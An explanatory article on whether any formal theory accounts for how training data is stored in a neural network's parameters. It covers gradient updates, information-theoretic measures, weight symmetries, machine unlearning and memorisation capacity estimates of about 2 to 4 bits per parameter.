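# Is there a formal theory of how training data is distributed across a model's parameters?

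## What would a theory of where training data goes have to explain?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. Training uses a dataset to set them, but the trained model does not include the dataset itself. When a language model recites the opening of a famous novel or names the capital of Mongolia, it relies on its parameters alone, unless the answer is in the prompt or the model has a search tool. Some information from the data must therefore be stored in the parameters. Anyone who wants to delete a person's records from a model, or to learn why it produced a certain sentence, needs to know how much information was stored, which parameters hold it, and which parts of the training text it came from.

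### How one example changes the parameters

A large language model can have billions or trillions of parameters, and nobody knows how to choose good values for them in advance. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers start with random values and give the model one task, predicting the next word in a snippet of text. The model repeats this task trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm nudges the parameters to make the correct answer slightly more likely.

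A more exact account needs a few terms. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of a word. The parameters sit in layers, successive stages of computation that each work on the output of the stage before. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, a layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. The loss is the number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For a language model it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a probability of one half costs one bit and a probability of one quarter costs two. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Training moves every parameter against its slope:

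new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

In symbols, this is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the full set of parameters, t is the step number, η is the step size and L is the loss.

A toy network shows what the rule does. It has two layers with one parameter each, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and predicts a × b × x for an input x. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. The first example has input 1 and correct answer 1. The network predicts 0.2, so the error is −0.8, and the slopes of the loss are −0.32 for a and −0.40 for b. One step moves a to 0.532 and b to 0.440, which raises the prediction to about 0.234. This single example changed both parameters, and the size of each change depended on the value of the other parameter.

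The same holds in a large network. Almost every parameter has some influence on the output, so almost every parameter has a nonzero slope, and one sentence of training text shifts nearly all of them by a tiny amount. But a neuron that is switched off for a given input passes no gradient to its incoming weights. Similarly, in a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, a token does not update the blocks it skips.

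Developers train on batches of examples. They add up or average the losses on all the tokens in a batch, then take one step. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so the batch's update is a sum of separate pushes, one for each token of each example. Suppose we add to the toy case a second example with input 2 and correct answer 1. The first example alone pushes a up by 0.032 and the second alone by 0.048, so a batch of the two pushes it up by 0.080. No one can tell from the final value of a, 0.58, how much each example contributed. The order of the examples also matters. If the network takes the second example after the first, the second example's push on a shrinks from 0.048 to about 0.047, because the first has already changed both parameters.

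In principle, one could record exactly how much each training token changed each parameter at every step. Under the plain update rule, the trained parameters equal their initial values plus the sum of these changes. But this record would be too large to serve as a theory. One unconfirmed estimate gives GPT-4 1.7 trillion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, so a single pass through the data would produce about 2 × 10²⁵ entries. Even if someone could store them, they would not be an adequate theory, because later changes can cancel earlier ones, each change depends on everything the network saw before it, and how far a parameter moved may have little to do with what the finished model can recall. Language-model developers also mostly use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step based on its past gradients. The gradient is still a sum over tokens, but the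 step no longer divides cleanly among them.

### Three separate questions

Suppose forty web pages in the training data contain the same ten-digit telephone number, and the model can reproduce it. Asking where the number went combines three questions that need different mathematics.

A theory would have to explain how much of the training data a model holds, where the model holds it, and which examples it came from. Suppose a model learns a random ten-digit number from forty pages. The natural unit for the amount is the bit, and the number contains about 33 bits, however many pages repeat it. Its location could be described in terms of parameters, layers or blocks, but training on the forty pages changes nearly every parameter, so the question has no obvious answer until someone defines "where". Each page also pushes the model towards the number, and removing any one page would probably change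 nothing, so a method has to decide how to divide the credit among them. Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. For example, a researcher could establish that the model holds the 33 bits without knowing which parameters are responsible or which pages they came from.

Telephone numbers are also an easy case, because each one is a discrete string. Most of what a useful model learns is patterns that run across many examples. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes information that is directly observable in the training data from latent information, which a model has put together from many sources. For example, a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training set, train a new model on the rest, and still get outputs that resemble him. It is unclear what a list of source examples for such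 latent information would contain. A theory therefore has to specify which kind of information it is counting.

### What would make an answer a formal theory

Researchers can answer any of these questions for one model by experiment and still have no theory. Five tests separate the two:

1. It defines its quantities. If someone claims that a model holds 33 bits about a document, another person with the same model and the same definition must arrive at the same figure.
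2. It derives its results from the training rule and the data. A curve fitted to measurements is a summary of them, however well it fits.
3. It makes predictions before anyone has measured the outcome. Explaining a known effect afterwards is much easier.
4. It covers realistic models: deep, nonlinear networks trained on natural data with the optimisers that developers actually use.
5. It states its domain of validity, so that a user knows when to stop trusting it.

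Work can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and amount of data, forecast well, but nobody can derive their exponents from first principles in realistic settings. The final section applies the five tests to the results discussed in between.

### The case that a theory is coming

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory is already emerging, which they call learning mechanics, after the branches of physics. They start from the fact that the architecture, dataset, loss and update rule are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight and gradient. The difficulty is that these ingredients interact in a nonlinear system with an enormous number of dimensions. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic post by a researcher in the area,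 makes the same point by comparing deep learning with the history of physics. Physicists usually found the special cases before the underlying law, whereas deep learning researchers know the lowest-level law from the start but lack useful special cases.

Simon and colleagues collect five kinds of evidence: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width that simplify the mathematics, empirical laws about large-scale quantities, progress in understanding hyperparameters (the settings, such as step size, that developers choose before training), and patterns that recur across quite different models.

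They set seven requirements for the finished theory. It should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from a first-principles description of training, and mathematical, meaning that it makes unambiguous quantitative statements. It should be predictive, with claims that simple, repeatable experiments can check. It should be comprehensive enough to cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together, though they add that a theory that included every detail would be useless. It should also be intuitive, useful and humble, where humble means explicit about where the theory breaks down. Four of the seven correspond closely to the tests above. Intuitiveness and usefulness are good reasons to want a theory, but a formal theory could lack both. As for humility, they expect the mature theory to hold for the large systems people care about and to fail in many small,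 handcrafted cases. At present, the exact solutions are mostly for small, handcrafted cases.

With hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of tokens, they write, a detailed theory that tracks individual parameters in practical systems "seems all but hopeless". They aim instead for a theory like the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules.

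One of their examples of such a law concerns the curvature of the loss surface in its most sharply curved direction. When a typical network trains by gradient descent on the full dataset, this curvature rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the step size. On a parabola with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, that factor drops below −1 and every step overshoots by more than the last. In real networks, the resulting oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, which holds the curvature near the threshold. There is still no quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks. The theory is respectable, but it describes the parameters as a whole and can't be used to find out what became of a particular document.

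The three questions therefore differ in how closely they fit learning mechanics. The answer to "how much" is a total, much as pressure is. The answer to "where", at the level of single parameters, is closer to the position of a molecule, and the programme might not provide it even if it succeeded completely. "Which examples" falls in between. Simon and colleagues list methods of data attribution, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to an output, among theory's existing practical uses.

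They also answer five objections. The first is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that the field has grown, and that other sciences also took decades, which is a reason for patience more than evidence that a theory will come. A harder objection is that theorists understand only objects far more primitive than a large language model. They largely concede this, and hope in the near term for "local theories" of separate pieces. To people who care only about high-level behaviour, they reply that deep learning needs study at several levels, as living things need physics, biology and psychology. To people who want a theory of data instead, they reply that both are necessary. This matters especially for any account of where training data goes, because such an account would have to describe what natural text contains, and *Thoughts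 on learning mechanics* reports no satisfying theory of data so far. The final objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. They answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from scientists working with AI, and that human oversight needs a theory people can read.

In *Quick paper review*, a reviewer on the Alignment Forum thought this last reply was the weakest, and found the case for *some* theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. The complaint is partly about the third test, because the reviewer thinks the field has so far mainly explained effects that were already known. The exception is a set of rules for adjusting hyperparameters as models grow, which the reviewer thinks engineers could have found by experiment or from toy models. The reviewer also sees no hope that learning mechanics will help us understand the algorithms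 that any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues do not go that far, and expect their programme to support the researchers who study those algorithms.

Others want a theory that connects training data to a model's internal structure more directly. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents a mathematical framework for this, which Hoogland hopes to use to select data that produces the desired behaviour. Simon and colleagues see this work as a search for the same mechanics with different tools.

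### The view from data deletion

European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, so lawyers and engineers have had to ask what erasure could mean for a trained network. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Mechanical Mind*, Manab (2024) writes that "we do not know which parameter in reality captures which information". Unconfirmed figures for GPT-4 put its training tokens above its parameters in number, so Manab reasons that a handful of parameters might hold each token while each parameter helps to hold several. With a map of what each parameter holds, deleting one or two values should then make the model forget a sentence. The update rule doesn't support that guess, because training on a sentence changes nearly every parameter. Manab is more convincing about the privacy risk of such a map. Meta has publicly released the weights of its LLaMA models, and a method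 that could recover training data from parameters would expose any personal data those weights contain.

Bogen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more carefully. They write that there is no way to cleanly identify and delete a specific training example from a model's parameters, because the parameters are not directly interpretable. A developer can delete a record from the dataset before training, but removing its influence afterwards is harder. The reference method is to remove the record and train a new model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive. According to the survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), the accuracy of most cheaper methods remains poorly understood and their fundamental limits are largely unknown.

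Some researchers who work on deletion think that training data can be mapped to parameters. *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (2022) assumes that large networks typically tie specific subsets of their parameters to specific samples. Its method uses a statistical test to select the parameters that matter for a given sample and updates only those. The researchers applied it to networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, including face-recognition models, and report that it could unlearn single samples and whole classes.

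That premise can be true even though training on each example changes almost every parameter, because a small share of the parameters may account for most of the effect on the model's predictions for that example. The changes an example makes to the weights are different from the set of weights needed to recall it, so a claim about where the data is stored cannot be right or wrong until it is clear which one it refers to.

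## Can stored information be assigned to individual parameters?

Information theory defines exactly how much one quantity reveals about another, measured in bits. Researchers can use it to define how much all of a model's weights together reveal about the training data, though the total depends on choices they have to make first. Dividing that total among the individual weights fails even in a network with only two weights.

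### How many bits the weights carry

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the 33 bits in the earlier ten-digit telephone number are its entropy. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

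Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy remaining in X once Y is known. If knowing a model's weights narrows the ten-digit number down to a thousand equally likely candidates, about 10 bits of uncertainty remain, so the weights carry about 23 bits of information about it.

In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), Achille and Soatto apply this to training. They treat the dataset D as a random draw. The trained weights w are random too, because they depend on D, the initial values and the randomness of the training steps. The information in the weights is I(w; D). It is zero if training ignores the data and equals the entropy of D if someone could reconstruct the dataset from the weights.

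This definition needs a range of datasets that the source might have produced. For one finished model and one known dataset, there is no uncertainty to measure. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how much a model helps to compress a particular text.

Deterministic training causes a worse problem. If a developer fixes the initial values and the order of the examples, the dataset determines the weights completely, so I(w; D) equals the entropy of the weights. If the data and the weights are real numbers, this is usually infinite, because a real number has endless digits. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that two continuous variables have infinite mutual information whenever one is a continuous function of the other. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*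 (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) points out that the mutual information is infinite even for a procedure that only reports the average of some Gaussian data, which hardly counts as memorising it.

Text is discrete, so its entropy is finite, but the answer is no more useful. If weights had unlimited precision, changing one word anywhere in the training set would almost certainly change at least one weight slightly. Each dataset would therefore produce its own set of weights, and by this definition every model would contain all of its training text. Rounding the weights reduces the amount of information measured but doesn't make the measurement more meaningful. According to *GILBO* (2018), a 32-bit number between −1 and 1 carries 26 bits about the real number it approximates, while the sign alone carries one. Such a count depends on the storage format, and many of the stored digits may not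 affect the model's behavior.

### Counting only the digits that matter

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) proposed adding Gaussian noise to each weight. The more noise a weight can tolerate while the network still predicts well, the less precise its value needs to be and the less information it holds.

To express this in bits, they imagine a sender who has the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its remaining errors so the receiver can work out the correct outputs. Before training, the two agree on a prior P, a probability distribution for each weight. After training, the sender has a second distribution Q for each weight, centred on the trained value and as wide as the noise.

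The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value for a weight from Q and sends it in a code based on P, which takes many bits. But once the receiver has the correct outputs, they can rerun the training, work out Q and recover the random bits that the sender used. Subtracting the recovered bits from the message length leaves, for each weight, the average of log(Q/P) under Q. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

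For example, let the prior be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with trained value m and noise of standard deviation s then takes ln(1/s) + (s² + m² − 1)/2 nats to describe, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With m = 1, that is about 3.3 bits for s = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for s = 0.01, so one more decimal place of precision adds about 3.3 bits. Without noise, the number of bits is again infinite. A weight whose distribution equals the prior after training takes 0 bits.

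The mutual information I(w; D) exactly equals the average of KL(Q ‖ P) over datasets when P is the true distribution of the trained weights across all datasets and training runs. Nobody can calculate that distribution for a real network, because it would mean training on every dataset the source could have produced. Using any other prior overestimates the mutual information. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, likewise note that no one can calculate such quantities analytically outside simple problems, and they work with bounds.

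Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, give the repaired quantity a general form. Choose P before seeing the data, then find the Q that minimises

expected loss on D under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ P)

The information in the weights is the KL term at the minimum. The constant β sets how much extra loss is acceptable for each bit saved, so a larger β leaves fewer bits. The measured amount depends on the prior, the distributions allowed for Q, and β.

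Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of prior, which they compare to choosing a unit of measurement. I think this comparison understates the problem, because changing the prior doesn't multiply every measurement by the same factor, as changing the unit does. In their toy experiment, a model with a one-dimensional parameter learned the mean of 100 numbers. The information in its weights was about 4 nats by Shannon's definition, which uses the true distribution of trained weights as the prior. With the best Gaussian prior, it was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats.

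They care more about how the measure changes than about its absolute value. They trained networks on different numbers of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Networks trained on fewer classes had lower Fisher information, which measures how sharply a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Fisher information largely determines the Gaussian version of their measure, so the measure seems to track how much there is to learn, but it gives a total for the whole network rather than an amount for each parameter.

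Steinke and Zakynthinou fix the definition without adding noise. They imagine n pairs of examples, with a coin flip deciding which member of each pair goes into the training set. They measure how much information the weights give about the coin flips to someone who already knows all 2n examples. This is at most one bit per pair, even for deterministic training with continuous weights. It is a good measure of whether someone could recognise the training examples, but a poor one of how much of their content the model holds, because a model that had memorised a random ten-digit number would score at most one bit for it instead of 33.

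### Two weights that share one bit

Hinton and van Camp assume that the noise in each weight is independent of the rest, so their total is a sum with one term per weight. Achille and Soatto's assumptions also give a sum over weights, but as an upper bound. Each term in such a sum can look like a measure of how much of the data is in that weight.

Consider a network f(x) = w2 · w1 · x in which each weight is +1 or −1. The correct answers in the training data are y = s · x, where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the data has one bit to teach. Training starts with a random sign for w1 and then sets w2 so that the product equals s. There are four equally likely outcomes:

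| s in the data | w1 | w2 | w2 · w1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Knowing only that w1 is +1 leaves the first and third rows, where s takes both values, so it reveals nothing about s. The same is true of knowing only that w2 is +1, which leaves the first and last rows. Each weight alone therefore carries 0 bits about s, but together they carry 1 bit because their product determines s. Cryptographers use the same method to split a secret between two people so that neither can read it alone.

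The chain rule for mutual information, I(s; w1, w2) = I(s; w1) + I(s; w2 | w1), can force a division. Here it gives 0 + 1, which assigns the whole bit to w2, but starting from w2 assigns the whole bit to w1. Averaging the two orders gives each weight half a bit. This is a fair convention, but neither weight alone gives any information about s.

The noisy-weight code gives another answer. If the weights must be independent and the network must always be right, Q must fix both signs. With an even prior, this takes one bit per weight, so the supposed map shows two bits, although the data supplied only one. The extra bit is the random initial sign of w1.

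The information in individual parameters can also add up to more than the total without any coding assumption. If a network computes ½(w1 + w2)x and training sets both weights to the same one-bit value s, each weight carries one bit, but the pair also carries only one. When we divide information among examples, the shares can instead add up to less than the total. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent examples, what a model memorises about each one adds up to at most what it memorises about the whole dataset. For example, a model that stored only whether two random bits match would hold one bit about the pair and none about either bit alone.

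These are extreme cases, and in a real network a single weight may well carry some information by itself. But the definitions don't guarantee that each weight has a share of the information, so a method that always assigns shares relies on an additional assumption.

### Different weights, same function

In the two-weight network, flipping both signs leaves the function unchanged. Large networks have many more such symmetries.

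The first is permutation. A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢ · x), where uᵢ holds neuron i's incoming weights, vᵢ is its outgoing weight, and φ is a nonlinear function. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! possible orders, and specifying one of them takes about 8,500 bits, none of which concern the data.

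The second symmetry is rescaling, which applies to ReLU networks. ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. As *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains, we can therefore multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's function, using a different c for each neuron. Smoother functions such as GELU do not have this exact symmetry, but the neurons of any ordinary MLP block can still be permuted without changing the network's function.

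Rescaling also changes the number of bits assigned to each weight. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has an input of 1, incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and enough noise in each weight to move the output by about 0.1. With the Gaussian prior used above, each weight requires 3.3 bits, for a total of 6.7. Rescaling with c = 4 changes the weights to 4 and 0.25. If the noise is adjusted so that each weight still moves the output by about 0.1, the incoming weight requires 12.3 bits and the outgoing weight 4.6. The total has more than doubled, and most of it now appears to be in the incoming weight, although the function and the tolerance are the same. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes more generally that networks with identical functions can have arbitrarily different KL divergences. It proposes comparing the distributions only after mapping the weights to a representation that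 rescaling doesn't change.

Achille and Soatto use a prior proportional to 1/|w| and noise proportional to the size of the weight, so rescaling a neuron doesn't change any weight's term. However, the probabilities in this prior don't add up to one, so the total contains an arbitrary constant. This approach also doesn't solve the problem in the two-weight network, which comes from the weights sharing a bit rather than from scale.

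A more thorough solution is to stop referring to individual weights. In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) note that many parameter settings give the same or nearly the same predictions. They add up the prior probability of all the settings whose predictions come within a chosen tolerance of the true model's, and define the code length as minus the logarithm of that sum. In the two-weight network, two of the four settings give the right sign, so the sum is one half and the code length is 1 bit. This is the correct total, and the method reaches it without assigning the bit to either weight.

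Some claims about where information is stored fail these tests. "The fact is in neuron 12" fails under permutation because 12 is only a label. "Large weights hold more of the data" fails under rescaling. Any claim about how a neuron's bits are divided between its incoming and outgoing weights also fails under rescaling if it relies on a fixed Gaussian prior.

Other claims remain true when neurons are reordered or rescaled. For example, a researcher can say that some neuron in the third layer responds to a certain name, and that switching it off removes the fact. This holds whatever the neuron's position in the layer or its scale, because switching it off removes its whole contribution. Reordering and rescaling also preserve the number of neurons that a fact depends on and the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Neither moves a neuron to another layer, so claims about layers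 can also remain true if they don't depend on the size of the weights, which rescaling shifts between neighbouring layers. The rescaling symmetry also leads to conservation laws during training, which bear on how learned information is distributed across layers.

### Does a particular training run settle the matter?

One might object that all of this concerns functions, whereas training produces one particular set of weights. If a developer trains a model once and neuron 12 ends up storing the capital of Mongolia, then that fact is in neuron 12 of that model. The location is arbitrary, since there are 1,000! equivalent models, but it is still definite in the model that was trained.

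Training does favour some parameter settings over others that compute the same function, particularly when the settings differ by rescaling. The toy model of Achille and colleagues had many parameter values with the same output, and stochastic gradient descent with small batches tended to end at values where the loss was less sensitive to small changes. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, also favours some scales over others. Training doesn't favour any particular order of neurons, however. Developers normally draw each neuron's initial weights from the same distribution, and swapping two neurons at the start swaps them throughout the run. Every order is therefore equally likely, and which neuron ends up with which function depends only on the random initial values.

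If we know the initial values, w2 carries the whole bit in the two-weight network and w1 carries none. But flipping the sign of either weight would reverse what the network has learned, so an experimenter who intervened on the weights would find both equally responsible. Even for a single run, "where" the bit is stored has two reasonable meanings that give different answers.

Ordinary gradient descent also changes both weights at once. In the earlier toy network a × b × x, one step on the first example, with correct answer 1, moved a to 0.532 and b to 0.440. If the correct answer had been −1, the step would have moved them to 0.452 and 0.340. Anyone who knows the starting values can tell from either weight alone which answer was in the data, so each weight carries the full bit. In a large network, one example shifts nearly every weight, so nearly every weight would carry the bit. Knowing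 the initial values therefore changes the answer from no weight holding the bit to almost all of them holding it. The solution is again to choose a noise level below which differences don't count.

Achille and colleagues trained an image network on handwritten digits from 2 to 9, then continued training it to tell 0 from 1. They ran the second stage twice with the same random seed, but replaced one randomly chosen example in the second run. The final weights differed, but by little compared with how far the weights could move before the loss changed noticeably. The researchers take this as a sign that the network was not memorising that example, so at that level of precision there was no stored copy to locate. This was one pair of runs on an easy task, and the result could be quite different for a rare telephone number in a language model.

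Given one trained model, a definition of "where" and a tolerance, a researcher can measure which weights or neurons matter for a particular fact. But the result is an observation about that model. A theory that starts from the dataset and the training rule could not predict that a fact will end up in neuron 12 rather than neuron 13, because every order of the neurons is equally likely. It could still predict how many neurons the fact will involve, or which layer they will be in.

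## How much training data can the parameters hold?

A model with P parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16P) possible settings. To reproduce whichever dataset it was trained on, it needs a different setting for each possible dataset, so it can hold at most 16 bits per parameter. Trained networks hold much less, with most measurements so far falling between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

### Theorems about capacity

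The oldest results concern the perceptron, a single-layer network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Its capacity is measured by how many randomly labeled points it can classify without error. Morris and colleagues credit Cover (1965) and Gardner (1988), among others, with finding that this capacity is up to 2 bits per parameter.

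Cover's argument counts labellings. There are 2^N ways to label N points. If the points are in general position (any d of them are linearly independent), the number of labellings that some choice of weights can produce is

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

For two weights and four points this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, which is half of the 16 possible labellings. The fraction is exactly one half whenever N = 2d, and the larger d is, the more steeply it falls as N/d passes 2. A perceptron with 100 weights can produce almost any labelling of 150 points but only about one in a thousand labellings of 250 points. It can therefore store about two random labels, or two bits, per weight. The theorem already assumes weights with unlimited precision, so the limit comes from the perceptron's single flat boundary, not from how the weights are stored.

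*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorize one label for each of N input sequences with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also proves that, up to such factors, no transformer can memorize every possible labelling with fewer. For a million sequences, that is on the order of 1,000 parameters, or a thousand labels per parameter.

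This doesn't contradict a limit in bits per parameter, because the theorem is about the number of parameters, and each one can be very long. Each parameter in the construction needs about √N bits, so the whole model needs about N bits. That is also the minimum, since N yes-or-no labels have 2^N possible patterns. If each parameter had only 16 bits, a million such labels would need at least 62,500 parameters.

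Kajitsuka and Sato's construction uses a stack of MLP blocks to turn each token into a number, chosen so that different sequences have different averages. One attention layer computes the average for each sequence, and more MLP blocks look up the label that belongs to it. The proof assumes that the vectors for different tokens are not too close together. Sontag (1997) proved that without an assumption of this kind, at least (N − 1)/2 parameters are necessary. Kajitsuka and Sato's proof also shows only that suitable parameters exist. It gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find them, and no developer trains with parameters a thousand bits long, so researchers have to measure what trained models hold.

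### Counting facts in invented biographies

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge natural text contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts instead. They generated between 10,000 and 10 million fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Apart from the name, each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li used sentence templates to turn these details into short biographies, then trained GPT-2-style models on them from scratch.

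They then looked at the loss on the tokens that state a fact and ignored the rest, because a model deserves no credit for predicting the standard phrases around them. With losses in bits, the amount learned about N people is

N × (log₂ N₀ − loss on the name) + N × (log₂ S₀ − loss on the attributes)

where N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. A model that guesses the attributes at random has a loss of log₂ S₀ = 47.6 bits and gets nothing for them, while a model that always knows them gets all 47.6. Allen-Zhu and Li prove, for a closely related kind of dataset, that a model with given losses needs at least about this many bits in its weights. The proof has to average over random datasets, because a designer could build a single fixed dataset into the architecture and need no trainable parameters at all.

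The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in 1,000 different wordings, the best models held slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. With 10 million people, the information about each person, including about 4 bits for the name, takes up the capacity of about 26 parameters. The number of bits per parameter hardly depended on the network's depth or width, provided it had at least two layers. After only 100 exposures, the best models held only about 1 bit per parameter.

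Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the models' capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Junk text in the training data had a larger effect. When there were seven junk tokens for every useful one, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised this to half.

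At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that these sources contain about 20.5 billion words, but the number of bits of knowledge in them is a rough guess.

### Measuring memorisation by compression

Morris and colleagues base their compression measure on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a computer can reproduce a string. Writing H(x) for this length and M for the trained model, the model's memorisation of x is the saving it makes possible:

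mem(x) = H(x) − H(x | M)

Part of this saving may have nothing to do with having seen x. A model that can do arithmetic will compress the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ even if they never appeared in its training data. To remove this part, they bring in a reference model R that stands for the general pattern of the data, and define unintended memorisation as

H(x | R) − H(x | R, M)

This is how much shorter the description becomes when M is available in addition to R.

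No algorithm can find the shortest description of every text, so researchers estimate its length from the models' predictions. Standard compression methods can use a model's predictions to encode a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it. When both models are available, the estimate uses the better of the two predictions, so a trained model that does no better than the reference model has memorised nothing. If the reference model needs 33 bits for a telephone number and the trained model needs 3, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it.

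For natural text, the answer depends on the choice of reference model, so the main experiment uses random data instead. Each training sequence has 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no general pattern to learn. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on datasets of increasing size, for a million steps each. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. The researchers took each model's highest total as its capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

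Repeating the experiment with 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters raised average capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Doubling the size of each parameter increased capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits don't store training data.

The models in these capacity experiments were small, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The paper also uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test a forecast about membership inference, the task of guessing whether a text was in the training data. A formula fitted to small models gave dataset sizes at which the large model should score 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. This supports the idea that the ratio of capacity to data matters in larger models too, but it doesn't directly measure their capacity.

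Models trained on web text memorised individual sequences when the dataset was small, and memorised less of each one as the dataset grew. With enough data, they could complete training passages from their openings about as often as unseen passages. Morris and colleagues conclude that, in this carefully deduplicated data, the models were completing those training passages by generalising.

### Why the estimates differ

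The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter has several possible causes. A model trained on random tokens can only memorise them, whereas a model trained on biographies must also learn to recognise names that span several tokens and to handle varied wording. The weights it uses for this are included in the parameter count but don't increase the number of facts it stores.

The studies also differ in how often they repeat the data. About 36,000 random sequences would fill a model with 6.9 million parameters, and at Morris and colleagues' batch size, training would repeat each one about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 1,000 exposures, although they doubt that longer training would have helped much. The task matters too. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels.

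The figure changes when developers train an adapter, a small set of new parameters added to a frozen model, instead of the whole model. The most common type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token experiment with adapters on a model of 2.2 million parameters. When they trained the whole model, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found. LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and the higher-rank ones stored more.

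Estimates of how much a set of parameters can store also depend on the rest of the network and the training the parameters received. Estimates after 16,000 training steps were 14% to 34% lower than after 256,000, when they were still rising slowly. On a frozen model with random weights, one adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the output layer's scale was so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplied the output scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

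The training method also affects how much of its capacity a model uses. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit codes in a fine-tuning dataset. With supervised training, which shows the model the correct answers, the model stored 92% of the codes' bits. With reinforcement learning, which only rewards the model's own answers, it stored none, because it rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded.

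### Does capacity grow faster than the number of parameters?

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned too few settings, and that transformers can do much better than a fixed number of facts per parameter. Their facts are random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), and the model has to name the third item given the first two. They used three relations, gave every entity its own token, and searched for the smallest width d, the length of the vector that represents each token, at which a one-layer transformer could learn every fact.

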